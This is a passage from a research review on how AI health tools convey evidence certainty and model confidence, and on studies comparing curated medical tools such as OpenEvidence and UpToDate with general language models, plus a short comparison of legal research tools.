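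| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |
| None | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |

Trust and perceived effectiveness were significantly lower with the low label than with the high label or no label, which didn't differ significantly from each other. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. That may be slightly too strong, since the averages without a label are about two-thirds of the way from the low-label averages to the high-label ones. Either way, leaving out a low rating makes weak evidence look better than it is.

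The drop in perceived effectiveness is harder to judge. Expecting a smaller effect makes sense if the evidence was rated low because of bias in favour of the treatment, but less sense if the trials were just small. The participants saw only a label, so they couldn't tell which reason applied.

Readers also notice a label more easily than they understand it. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, tested this in parallel trials in the United States and Norway, with 995 people in the analysis. Everyone read a summary of a real trial that tested whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. The summaries used plain wording such as "not very confident", GRADE wording with its symbol, or no explicit wording about certainty, and some also gave a margin of error. Participants were asked how sure one can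 be about the benefit, and the right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The table shows how many people chose it.

| Wording about certainty | US, no margin | US, with margin | Norway, no margin | Norway, with margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 22% | 42% | 46% |
| Plain | 37% | 28% | 53% | 37% |
| GRADE | 33% | 22% | 42% | 48% |

Each group had only 71 to 101 people, so many of these differences could be due to chance. When Holst and colleagues combined the two countries, plain wording was better than none, but it was unclear whether GRADE wording helped. Even with plain wording, just over half of the Norwegians and well under half of the Americans answered correctly.

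Adding the margin of error to plain wording worsened people's understanding of the overall certainty, because more of them chose "very unsure". The margin did help with the narrower question of what range of effects the trial allowed, but 73% of those who saw it still got that question wrong. Readers may treat each extra statement of doubt as a reason to distrust the finding, even when the rating already includes that uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2019) designed a German trial to test whether doubts add up in this way. Holst and colleagues report that participants who saw three sources of uncertainty thought a drug less effective than those who saw two.

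### What users believe about AI answers

Readers of an AI answer have to judge the model as well as the evidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measures the calibration gap, the difference between a model's confidence in an answer and the user's confidence in the same answer. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and the user gives it 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The paper also measures the discrimination gap, the difference between how well users and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

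People generally overestimate how accurate language models' answers are, according to a study led by Steyvers and reported by his university, UC Irvine (2025). Good calibration inside the model therefore isn't enough, because users may never learn how confident the model is. Steyvers and colleagues suggest training models to give explanations that let users gauge the uncertainty and better tell true answers from false ones.

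General warnings don't seem to convey the strength of evidence to readers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about the risks of AI health information reduced trust on every measure, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the AI. A warning that appears on every answer also can't help readers tell well-supported answers from poorly supported ones.

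More specific information can have the same limited effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in an AI answer to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but the researchers detected no change in how much participants relied on the model. A study this small could have missed a modest change, and some participants had little time to edit the answers.

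Showing sources often increases trust, whether or not the answer deserves it. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to judge pairs of answers before and after adding an explanation. Naming the source raised trust the most, though only for factual or technical questions. Trust didn't always match the quality of the answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one earlier experiment in which access to sources may have helped people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak.

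The difference may depend on whether people open the source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people checked facts with an AI system and could look at its evidence. Those who said they relied on the system less tended to use the evidence, while those who said they relied on it more tended to use its explanations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a rating behind a link would mostly reach people who were already sceptical.

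These experiments tested warnings, explanations and sources, so they bear only indirectly on evidence ratings. A direct test would repeat Schneider and colleagues' design with AI answers, vary the rating, and measure whether users' belief in each claim moved closer to how often such claims turn out to be true.

### Whether models use hedging words consistently

When a model chooses its own hedges, "probably" is informative only if the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They had each model answer the same question many times and measured its confidence in a statement as the share of answers that didn't contradict the statement. They took a phrase's meaning for a model to be the model's average confidence over all the statements in which it used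 that phrase, even if people use the phrase differently.

The confidence behind each phrase was fairly stable within one set of questions but shifted between sets. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence in one part of a set differed from the confidence behind it in another part by 0.11 on average, and the difference between sets was 0.26. If "probably" went with 75% confidence on one topic, it could easily go with 50% on another.

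Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its confidence was similar whichever phrase it used, so the errors would be small even if it chose phrases almost at random.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across sets of questions. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged statements, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A user can probably learn something from whether a model hedges, but not much from whether it wrote "probably" or "possibly".

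In an easier task, Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models 100 sampled probabilities for an event, such as a flood, and asked them to choose one of seven phrases for its likelihood and one of seven for the uncertainty of the prediction. Their calibration score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its choices were close to expert and IPCC definitions. It scored 0.37 on uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40. Most answers on uncertainty were in the middle of the scale, such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the exact summary figures didn't help, so the low scores weren't due to poor arithmetic.

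The test may exaggerate the weakness. It penalises a model for never using some of the phrases, but even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, which hardly justifies "completely uncertain". GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored the choices against the variance of the predictions instead. In any case, a developer who already has the number doesn't need a model to choose the phrase, because a lookup table can do it and is perfectly consistent.

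### From a corrected probability to a phrase

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a more flexible version of such a table, called RALC. It retrieves hedging phrases rather than evidence. It works in four steps, starting from an answer the model has already written.

1. Estimate the confidence. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times and RALC groups the answers by meaning. If 15 agree, the confidence *μ* is 0.75.
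2. Correct it, using a formula fitted to questions with known answers.
3. Look up phrases that convey the corrected confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases.

The correction in the second step is

$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w\,\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers. Suppose *w* is 0.8 and *b* is −0.5, which would suit an overconfident model. A confidence of 0.75 then becomes 0.59, and RALC looks for a phrase weaker than the one it would have chosen for 0.75.

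The list records a spread of interpretations for each phrase, because readers disagree about what a phrase means. To build it, Yeh and colleagues put each phrase into 20 sentences and had three small language models each score every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. RALC shortlists the phrases whose average score is closest to the corrected confidence and keeps the five whose spread matches best.

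The best version of RALC reduced the calibration error in the wording by 45% to 59% on the three sets of questions used to fit the correction, and by 30% to 62% when the correction came from a different set. RALC also did better than simply instructing a model to hedge.

The main weakness of these results is that the "readers" are the same three language models. Their scores agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.85). But the agreement may be partly circular, because the models' instructions included examples of human ratings from the benchmark that Yeh and colleagues used for this check. People might also respond to the hedges less than the models do.

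A curated tool would need an extra safeguard to keep RALC from changing the stated strength of the evidence. Suppose the tool's model is 97% confident in the sentence "zinc may shorten colds" because the Cochrane review concludes this. RALC might look up a phrase for 97% and rewrite the sentence as "zinc definitely shortens colds". The "may" describes the evidence, so a method that adjusts the model's confidence should not change it. The developer could lock the GRADE wording and let RALC change only statements about the model's reading of the review, such as "this review almost certainly covers your question".

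### Choosing what to display

An evidence rating and a model's confidence measure different things, which is a reason to show both, as the IPCC does with its two scales. But in the Norwegian and American trials, a second statement of uncertainty made some readers too doubtful. A tool should probably always show the evidence rating, and add the model's confidence only when a developer has tested it and it would change what the user does. For instance, a user needs to know if the model is unsure that the review covers children. If the tool shows both, each should be in a sentence that makes clear what it applies to, because bare labels such as "low" and "97%" can confuse readers.

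Each main claim should have its own rating. For example, the evidence for zinc's benefit and the evidence for its side effects have different ratings, so one label for the whole answer would be wrong about one of them. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade gives each answer a single letter, which is quicker to read but has this problem whenever an answer covers several outcomes.

But finer detail isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty displays for single words or word fragments, for relations within the answer, and for the answer as a whole. The word-level display made people agree with the AI more. The relation-level display made people click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they felt the checking had already been done. The study tested displays of the model's uncertainty rather than evidence ratings, but labelling the evidence for every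 clause could have a similar effect. Labelling only the two or three outcomes that matter to the decision seems a sensible compromise.

Numbers are best for quantities that someone has measured, such as days of illness or side effects per 100 people. Certainty of evidence has no number behind it, so words suit it better, and the trials favour plain words over GRADE's. A tool could combine the two for zinc:

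> Zinc may shorten a cold by about two days. Cochrane's reviewers were not very confident in this figure (low-certainty evidence), so new trials could change it. They were more confident that people who take zinc have more side effects, though not serious ones (moderate-certainty evidence).

This is longer than "yes, by about two days", but it gives readers the size of the benefit, the strength of the evidence and the source of the judgement without their having to click a link. The official label stays in brackets for clinicians who know the scheme.

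### Whether candour backfires

Developers and health officials may worry that admitting weak evidence will reduce trust and lead people to ignore sound advice, and the experiments partly support this worry. In both of Schneider and colleagues' experiments, the low label reduced trust. In the American trial by Holst and colleagues, interest in wearing glasses during a surge of COVID-19 was about 20 percentage points lower when the summary combined wording about certainty with a margin of error. In the study of patients with cancer and diabetes, 29% said they would follow only strong recommendations.

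A rating should usually lower trust in weak evidence. People who saw the infographic without a label trusted it more than its evidence justified. Schneider and colleagues argue that people running a public health campaign may be tempted to hide a low rating because they aim to persuade, but that disclosure is vital when someone is making an individual medical decision. People who ask a curated tool about a treatment are usually making that kind of decision.

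Expressing uncertainty doesn't always reduce trust. In trials by Holst and colleagues, adding a margin of error to the wording about certainty made the information seem less trustworthy to readers in Norway, but the drop in the United States was smaller and not statistically significant. They suggest that candour could preserve trust over time, because later changes in advice would seem less arbitrary. This is plausible, but the trials can't confirm it because they only measured reactions to a single summary.

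A more serious worry is that readers will dismiss sound advice because the evidence for it is weak. The advice to treat a patient on warfarin who is bleeding inside the skull rests on weak evidence, for example, and a reader who sees only "low certainty" might conclude that the treatment is optional. Hiding the rating would prevent this but would mislead the reader about the evidence. The tool can instead give the recommendation first and then explain it: "Guidelines strongly recommend treating this immediately. The evidence is weak, but the bleeding can be fatal, so the panel judged that waiting was the greater risk."

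## Curated tools compared with general models

Most doctors and patients choose between products, not between retrieval methods or rating schemes. Each product combines a model, a collection of sources, a search system and a writing style. In June 2026, two research groups published comparisons of such products on medical questions. One found general models clearly better, and the other found a curated tool clearly better.

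### General models ahead on three sets of questions

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and a new test. The final version uses three sets of questions:

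- 500 multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA
- 500 prompts from HealthBench
- 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and a language model checks each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. Some criteria concern communication or completeness, so a reply can lose points without containing an error.

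The general models did better on all three sets, but the leading model's advantage was not statistically significant on HealthBench's theme of responding under uncertainty. That theme is the part of the study closest to calibration, although it measures how a reply handles doubt rather than whether stated probabilities match results.

The real queries provide the best evidence. Three clinicians from a group of 12 scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced it. The researchers included the AI Overview from Google's search results as a baseline. The average scores and refusal rates come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study.

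| System | Average score | Queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the curated tools. They agreed much less about individual answers, with a reliability score between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging 1,800 sets of ratings removes most of the noise from this disagreement, but not any preference the raters share, such as a liking for fluent prose.

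Such a preference may explain part of OpenEvidence's low score. It averaged only 2.84 for clarity, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was communication rather than knowledge. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three.

The systems did not differ significantly in how often the clinicians flagged harmful content or hallucinations, but with only 100 queries, this is weak reassurance. A system that gave no harmful answers to 100 queries could still have a true rate of harmful answers of about 3%.

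UpToDate's refusals are harder to interpret. Refusing is the honest response when its collection doesn't contain an answer, but a tool that refused a fifth of queries at random would have the same refusal rate. A researcher would need to know how often UpToDate would have been wrong on the questions it refused to distinguish honest refusals from random ones. When a reviewer complained that the study didn't assess how systems handle uncertainty, the researchers offered the refusal rate as a proxy.

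The reviewers also objected that, in the first version, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the only judge on OpenAI's HealthBench, where an OpenAI model led. The researchers replaced it with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general models they were testing. A reviewer still considered this circular, and the researchers agreed to treat the clinicians' ratings as the primary evidence.

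The researchers queried the general models, which could search the web, through programming interfaces (APIs) and typed questions into the curated tools' websites by hand. They used the final general models in February 2026 but collected answers from OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and from UpToDate in November 2025 and February 2026. Some of the curated tools' answers therefore probably came from versions several months older than the general models.

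A reviewer also pointed out that the study did not compare citation quality, the feature that is supposed to make curated tools easier to trust.

### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, three general models that could search the web. The question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. A model lightly reworded each question to protect privacy. Then 149 practising US doctors compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which systems had produced them.

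For each pair, the doctors chose the better answer on five dimensions or called it a tie. The main measure is the win difference:

$$\text{win difference} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

For example, the doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, with ties in the rest, so the win difference for that pair is about 30 points. The table gives each system's average win difference against the other three when the doctors saw only the text of the answers.

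| Dimension | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | +3.5 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | +3.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | +0.5 |

OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, but the doctors behind these figures couldn't see the citations and had to judge the sources from the text, for example from a mention of a professional society's guideline. In a separate group of 49 doctors who also saw the citations, OpenEvidence's lead rose to 59.3 points on source quality and 35.7 points on accuracy. The citations may have made the answers look more accurate, since citations increased trust in other experiments, or they may have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence. Some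 of the rise could also be chance.

The doctors were asked which answer was easier to verify, and they barely agreed. When two of them rated the same pair of answers, their weighted kappa for verifiability was only 0.09, compared with 0.23 to 0.38 for the other dimensions. One doctor might have looked for named guidelines while another looked for short, specific claims. Neither would have needed to open a source and check that it supported the answer, which is what citation audits do.

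Accuracy ratings also depended on length. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win difference of +7 on accuracy when its answer was longer and −21 when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result. OpenEvidence led by 36 points when its answer was longer and by 17 when it was shorter.

The median rating took 127 seconds, which is enough time for a specialist to spot a familiar error or an odd recommendation but not to check much against the literature. And because every rating is a comparison, OpenEvidence could win even when both answers were wrong, so the results don't measure how often it was right.

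### Why the two studies disagree

The questions came from different sources, one set from users of a hospital's GPT and the other from users of OpenEvidence. The general models did better on the first set, and the curated tool did better on the second. Doctors may well send different kinds of question to different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre and wasn't involved in the *Nature Medicine* study, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case.

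But the source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both groups also used HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues found that the general models did better on a sample of 500 prompts, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence scored 14.1 points higher on accuracy on 187 questions. The different samples might account for some of this, but the studies also differed in how they judged answers, which versions of the systems they tested and how they accessed them.

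| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real queries | 100, from a hospital's GPT | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Raters of real queries | 12 clinicians | 149 doctors matched by specialty |
| Scoring of real queries | Each answer alone, 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Judges on HealthBench | Three language models, with set criteria | Doctors, side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | API |
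| General models | February 2026 versions | June 2026 versions |

Bias among the model judges also seems an incomplete explanation. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the doctors' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the doctors' (−0.20 on average). Yet the model judges generally agreed with the doctors that OpenEvidence was best. HealthBench's fixed criteria may matter more, because an answer written for a busy doctor can omit things that a criterion rewards.

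Differences in how the studies handled clarity could also have affected the result. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity at NYU, where the researchers kept each system's own formatting because it affects how clinicians use the answer. Feng and colleagues displayed every answer in the same layout and did not include clarity among their five dimensions. They collected OpenEvidence's answers through its API, partly to avoid the formatting problems and cut-off text that can come from copying a web page.

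The general models in the Real-POCQi study were at a disadvantage because they received each question with little instruction about the setting, whereas OpenEvidence had been built for this audience. Feng and colleagues accept that better prompts might have improved the general models' results. They describe OpenEvidence's win as evidence that careful engineering for one group of users works, not that general models are unsuited to the task.

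### Interests on both sides

OpenEvidence demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the first study and asked for a public apology. The company alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for its API to power a competing in-house medical AI, and that the study appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the NYU researchers, told Spichak that they stand by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the hospital and the journal require. The researchers first submitted the study on 1 December 2025, but that date alone doesn't settle the dispute.

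The company also argued that general models had been trained on the public test questions, a complaint Kucharski describes in *Benchmark bickering*. This is a fair objection to the results on MedQA and HealthBench, but it doesn't apply to the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public.

UpToDate criticised the test because its sample was small, it lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard and outsiders can't reproduce it. The researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set of queries.

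Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and the 1.2% who completed the evaluation may not be typical. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers respond that OpenEvidence also led among doctors without an account, by 22.6 points on accuracy compared with 33.8 among account holders. The statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which.

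They also released every question, answer and rating, which makes their study easier to check than the NYU one. Outside specialists could now compare each claim in the answers with its source.

### Knowing a guideline and using it

Both studies give a system one overall impression per answer, or a few. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tried to find out where systems go wrong when they use evidence. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, appeared in November 2026. It has 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels:

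- 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends
- 852 short cases that state the clinical question and supply the information needed to answer it
- 365 real laboratory reports that don't state the problem, so the system has to find it

For instance, one report contains results that a doctor could use to estimate the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. A good reply would notice the abnormal results, calculate a standard risk index, find the rule for interpreting it, apply that rule to the patient and recommend a next step.

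Doctors wrote separate criteria for these steps and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. They matched the wording to the certainty of the evidence, so a criterion might distinguish "suggestive of" from "diagnostic of". The score for a set of items is

$$\mathrm{ETS} = \frac{\sum_i s_i P_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

where *P*<sub>i</sub> is the number of points earned on item *i*, *D*<sub>i</sub> is the maximum, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is 0 if the reply contains a listed safety-critical error and 1 otherwise. If a system earns 8 out of 10 on one item and 9 out of 10 on another but makes a safety-critical error on the second, its score is 8/20, or 0.40.

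The ten systems included eight general models and two medical ones, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4. All ten got at least 311 of the 319 guideline questions right. Scores fell to between 0.29 and 0.66 on the short cases and between 0.18 and 0.45 on the laboratory reports. For the reports, these are the average scores at each step:

| Step | Average score | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the relevant information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 |
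| Calculate an index or score | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 |
| Match the case to evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 |
| Apply the evidence | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 |
| Recommend next steps | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 |

The low score for matching evidence is partly due to how replies were scored. A reply had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts contained only an instruction to interpret the case. A system could therefore apply the right rule, reach the right conclusion and still get no points for matching, which helps explain why every system scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it. A reply that relied on an equivalent international guideline might also have lost points.

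Still, the results suggest that access to guidelines isn't the main obstacle. General models already recall guideline recommendations almost perfectly when a question names the guideline, so a collection that supplies the same text would add little for those questions. The collection might be more useful if it also helped the system recognise which recommendation fits the patient.

OpenEvidence ranked first on the laboratory reports (0.447) and scored highest for applying evidence (0.702). On the short cases it ranked seventh (0.363), while Baichuan-M4 ranked first (0.658). These uneven results make it hard to say that medical systems as a group are better than general models. Zhao and colleagues also used OpenEvidence through its website, submitted each item only once, and didn't test general models with added retrieval.

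### Triage and missing information

An earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant, found that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave OpenEvidence the same 960 prompts, built from 30 clinical scenarios.

OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, a far lower rate than ChatGPT Health's. Over-triage matters too, because a system can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital. OpenEvidence recommended too much care for 68.0% of patients who could have stayed at home, only slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%. But the two sets of answers come from separate studies, and either company may have changed its product in between.

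OpenEvidence made fewer triage errors when the prompt included objective clinical data, such as test results. It under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the prompt described only symptoms and none when it included the data. Among patients who needed only home care, the share for whom it recommended too much care fell from 78.7% to 57.8%.

It declined to choose a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 responses. All 65 were responses to prompts that described only symptoms, in patients who needed either routine care or none beyond home care. Declining when the prompt lacks test results seems sensible, and we can learn more from these refusals than from UpToDate's overall rate because we know which prompts led to them. Jia and colleagues argue that researchers should count refusals as a separate outcome, since a refusal could prompt a doctor to order a useful test or could delay care.

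This test has known right answers, but as in the others, systems didn't have to give a probability. A system that answers "go to hospital" with 95% confidence would get the same score as one that gives that answer with 55% confidence.

### Legal research tools

Researchers have made a similar comparison in law. Legal publishers don't grade evidence as Cochrane does, but the rulings they collect differ in authority, since some courts bind others and later rulings can overturn earlier ones. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial research tools and GPT-4 on just over 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

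GPT-4, which had no access to the collections, hallucinated on 43% of questions. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, hallucinated on 17% and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. The remaining answers were incomplete, for example because the tool refused or didn't support its statements with a source. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's and 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinations.

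Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI. But more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, so hallucinations made up over 40% of the remaining answers. A tool can therefore have a low error rate because it answers fewer questions, and readers would miss this if a study reported only the errors.

Good sources alone don't prevent some of the failures. Lexis+ AI described a standard for judging abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had overturned it in 2022. The earlier ruling is real and once had the highest authority, as did the stroke guidelines on compression stockings. A record of later rulings could have caught the error, but a label for the court's rank wouldn't have.

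The vendors disputed what the test measured. In the first version, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI because Thomson Reuters hadn't given them access to its Westlaw tool. The company objected that this was the wrong product for general legal research, and later gave them access to the Westlaw tool. It also reported accuracy of about 90% in its own tests, based on how customers use the tool. LexisNexis said its promise of "hallucination-free" results meant that linked citations lead to real documents, not that the answers would be perfect.

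Both replies have some merit. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult questions, including some with false premises, so the error rates don't apply directly to everyday use. A link to a real case is also useful, but a lawyer could easily take "hallucination-free" to mean that the linked case supports the answer.

GPT-4 couldn't search in this test, so we can't infer from its higher error rate whether a curated legal collection is better than the open web. The models are also old now.

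### Later models and a clue about products

Newer systems score so close to perfect that the exam comparison is almost useless. OpenEvidence's Darwin model, introduced in September 2026, answered all 660 MedQA questions in its test correctly, according to TechTarget. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, so each missed between two and six questions. The *Nature Medicine* study's finding that curated tools scored lower than general models on exam questions is therefore out of date, at least for OpenEvidence's strongest model.

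Another benchmark, NOHARM, tests whether medical advice could hurt a patient. One of the *Nature Medicine* reviewers noted that a specialised system narrowly beat the best general model in the 2025 version. In July 2026, researchers at Stanford and Harvard released results for 45 language models and four clinical AI systems. The language models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and the clinical systems included OpenEvidence and the doctors' network Doximity (Fortune, 2026).

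In its press release, OpenEvidence (2026) emphasised that doctors in the study who could consult any resource chose OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. This measures the tool's popularity, not the safety of its answers. In September the company reported that Darwin scored 87.2% on NOHARM, ahead of the next-best models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Darwin was still a research preview, so its score doesn't describe the answers that most OpenEvidence users were getting.

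These tests also cover different subjects from those users ask about. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of a study in *JAMA*, reports that 33.1% of clinicians' questions to the tool concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, whereas most published evaluations focus on diagnosis and exams. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. Feng and colleagues had specialists judge the answers, which is the best way to find errors, but many users would find them harder to spot. Three of the *JAMA* study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

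An earlier comparison, from April 2026, nearly held the model constant. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) built HealthBench Professional from clinicians' tasks and compared GPT-5.4 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, an OpenAI product that runs the same model. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59 inside the product, according to Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)*. The older GPT-5.2 scored 45.9. The product around the model added about 11 points, five times the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

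OpenAI built both the product and the test, so their designers may have had similar ideas about what makes a good answer. A product can also change the search, instructions, sources and format all at once. The result suggests that what surrounds a model matters a great deal, but we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from better sources.

### What the comparisons can't separate

The same difficulty affects every comparison of finished products. Suppose a curated tool gains four points of accuracy from its sources, but its base model is seven points weaker than its competitor's. The tool would lose by three points, and a reader might conclude that the sources were useless. If it had a stronger base model and poor sources, it could win, and a reader might credit the sources.

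In both medical studies from June, the general models could search the web, so they could find many of the same guidelines and abstracts as the curated tools. The studies therefore compared two ways of finding and presenting evidence. Neither study recorded which documents each system retrieved, varied the ratings, or checked whether the ratings affected the answers. The curated tools' answers in the *Nature Medicine* study also predate OpenEvidence's letter grades.

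We have some evidence about which products doctors prefer, but the largest gap is in calibration, where we have almost no evidence about whether curated tools do better than general models. None of these medical comparisons asked the systems for probabilities and calculated a Brier score or an expected calibration error. Refusals and hedging are related to calibration but can't replace it, because a tool could refuse the right questions and still be badly overconfident on the rest.

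### A test that changes only the sources and grades

To answer that question, a researcher would have to hold everything else constant and vary only the documents and their ratings. Five conditions would be enough to separate the main effects:

| Condition | Documents | Evidence ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No documents | None | None |
| Open web | Web pages | None added |
| Curated, unrated | Guidelines and reviews | Removed |
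| Curated, rated | The same passages | Real |
| Curated, shuffled | The same passages | Swapped at random between claims |

Comparing results from the open web and the unrated collection would measure the effect of selecting the sources, and comparing the unrated and rated versions would measure the effect of the ratings. The shuffled version would test whether the model uses the content of the ratings. If real and shuffled ratings improved calibration equally, the model would probably just be responding more cautiously whenever a label was present.

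Deleting the word "low" doesn't fully remove a rating, because reviews that follow GRADE's templates also express certainty through their verbs. For example, "may shorten colds" implies a low rating. To keep the model from inferring the real rating from the wording, the researcher would need to rewrite such sentences neutrally in the unrated condition and match them to the false rating in the shuffled one.

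The questions must have outcomes that aren't in the collection. A researcher could freeze the collection at a certain date and ask about treatments that large trials tested later. Those trials should be newer than the model's training data, because a model trained on the results could answer without using the evidence. The advice on compression stockings would have made a good test in 2008, before the results of the large trial came out. A well-calibrated model with the information that the evidence was indirect should have given the recommendation less than full confidence.

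For every question, the model would say whether it would rather abstain, but would give an answer and a probability either way. The researcher could then check whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong, which nobody could determine from UpToDate's 19%. Specialists who don't know which test condition produced each answer could check a sample of the citations. Repeating the test with a weaker and a stronger model would show whether sources and grades still help as models improve.

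The number of questions depends on how often the answers change. Suppose that adding ratings corrects 10% of answers and spoils 5%, a net gain of five points. If *a* is the share corrected and *b* the share spoiled, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,\bigl[a + b - (a-b)^2\bigr]}{(a-b)^2}$$

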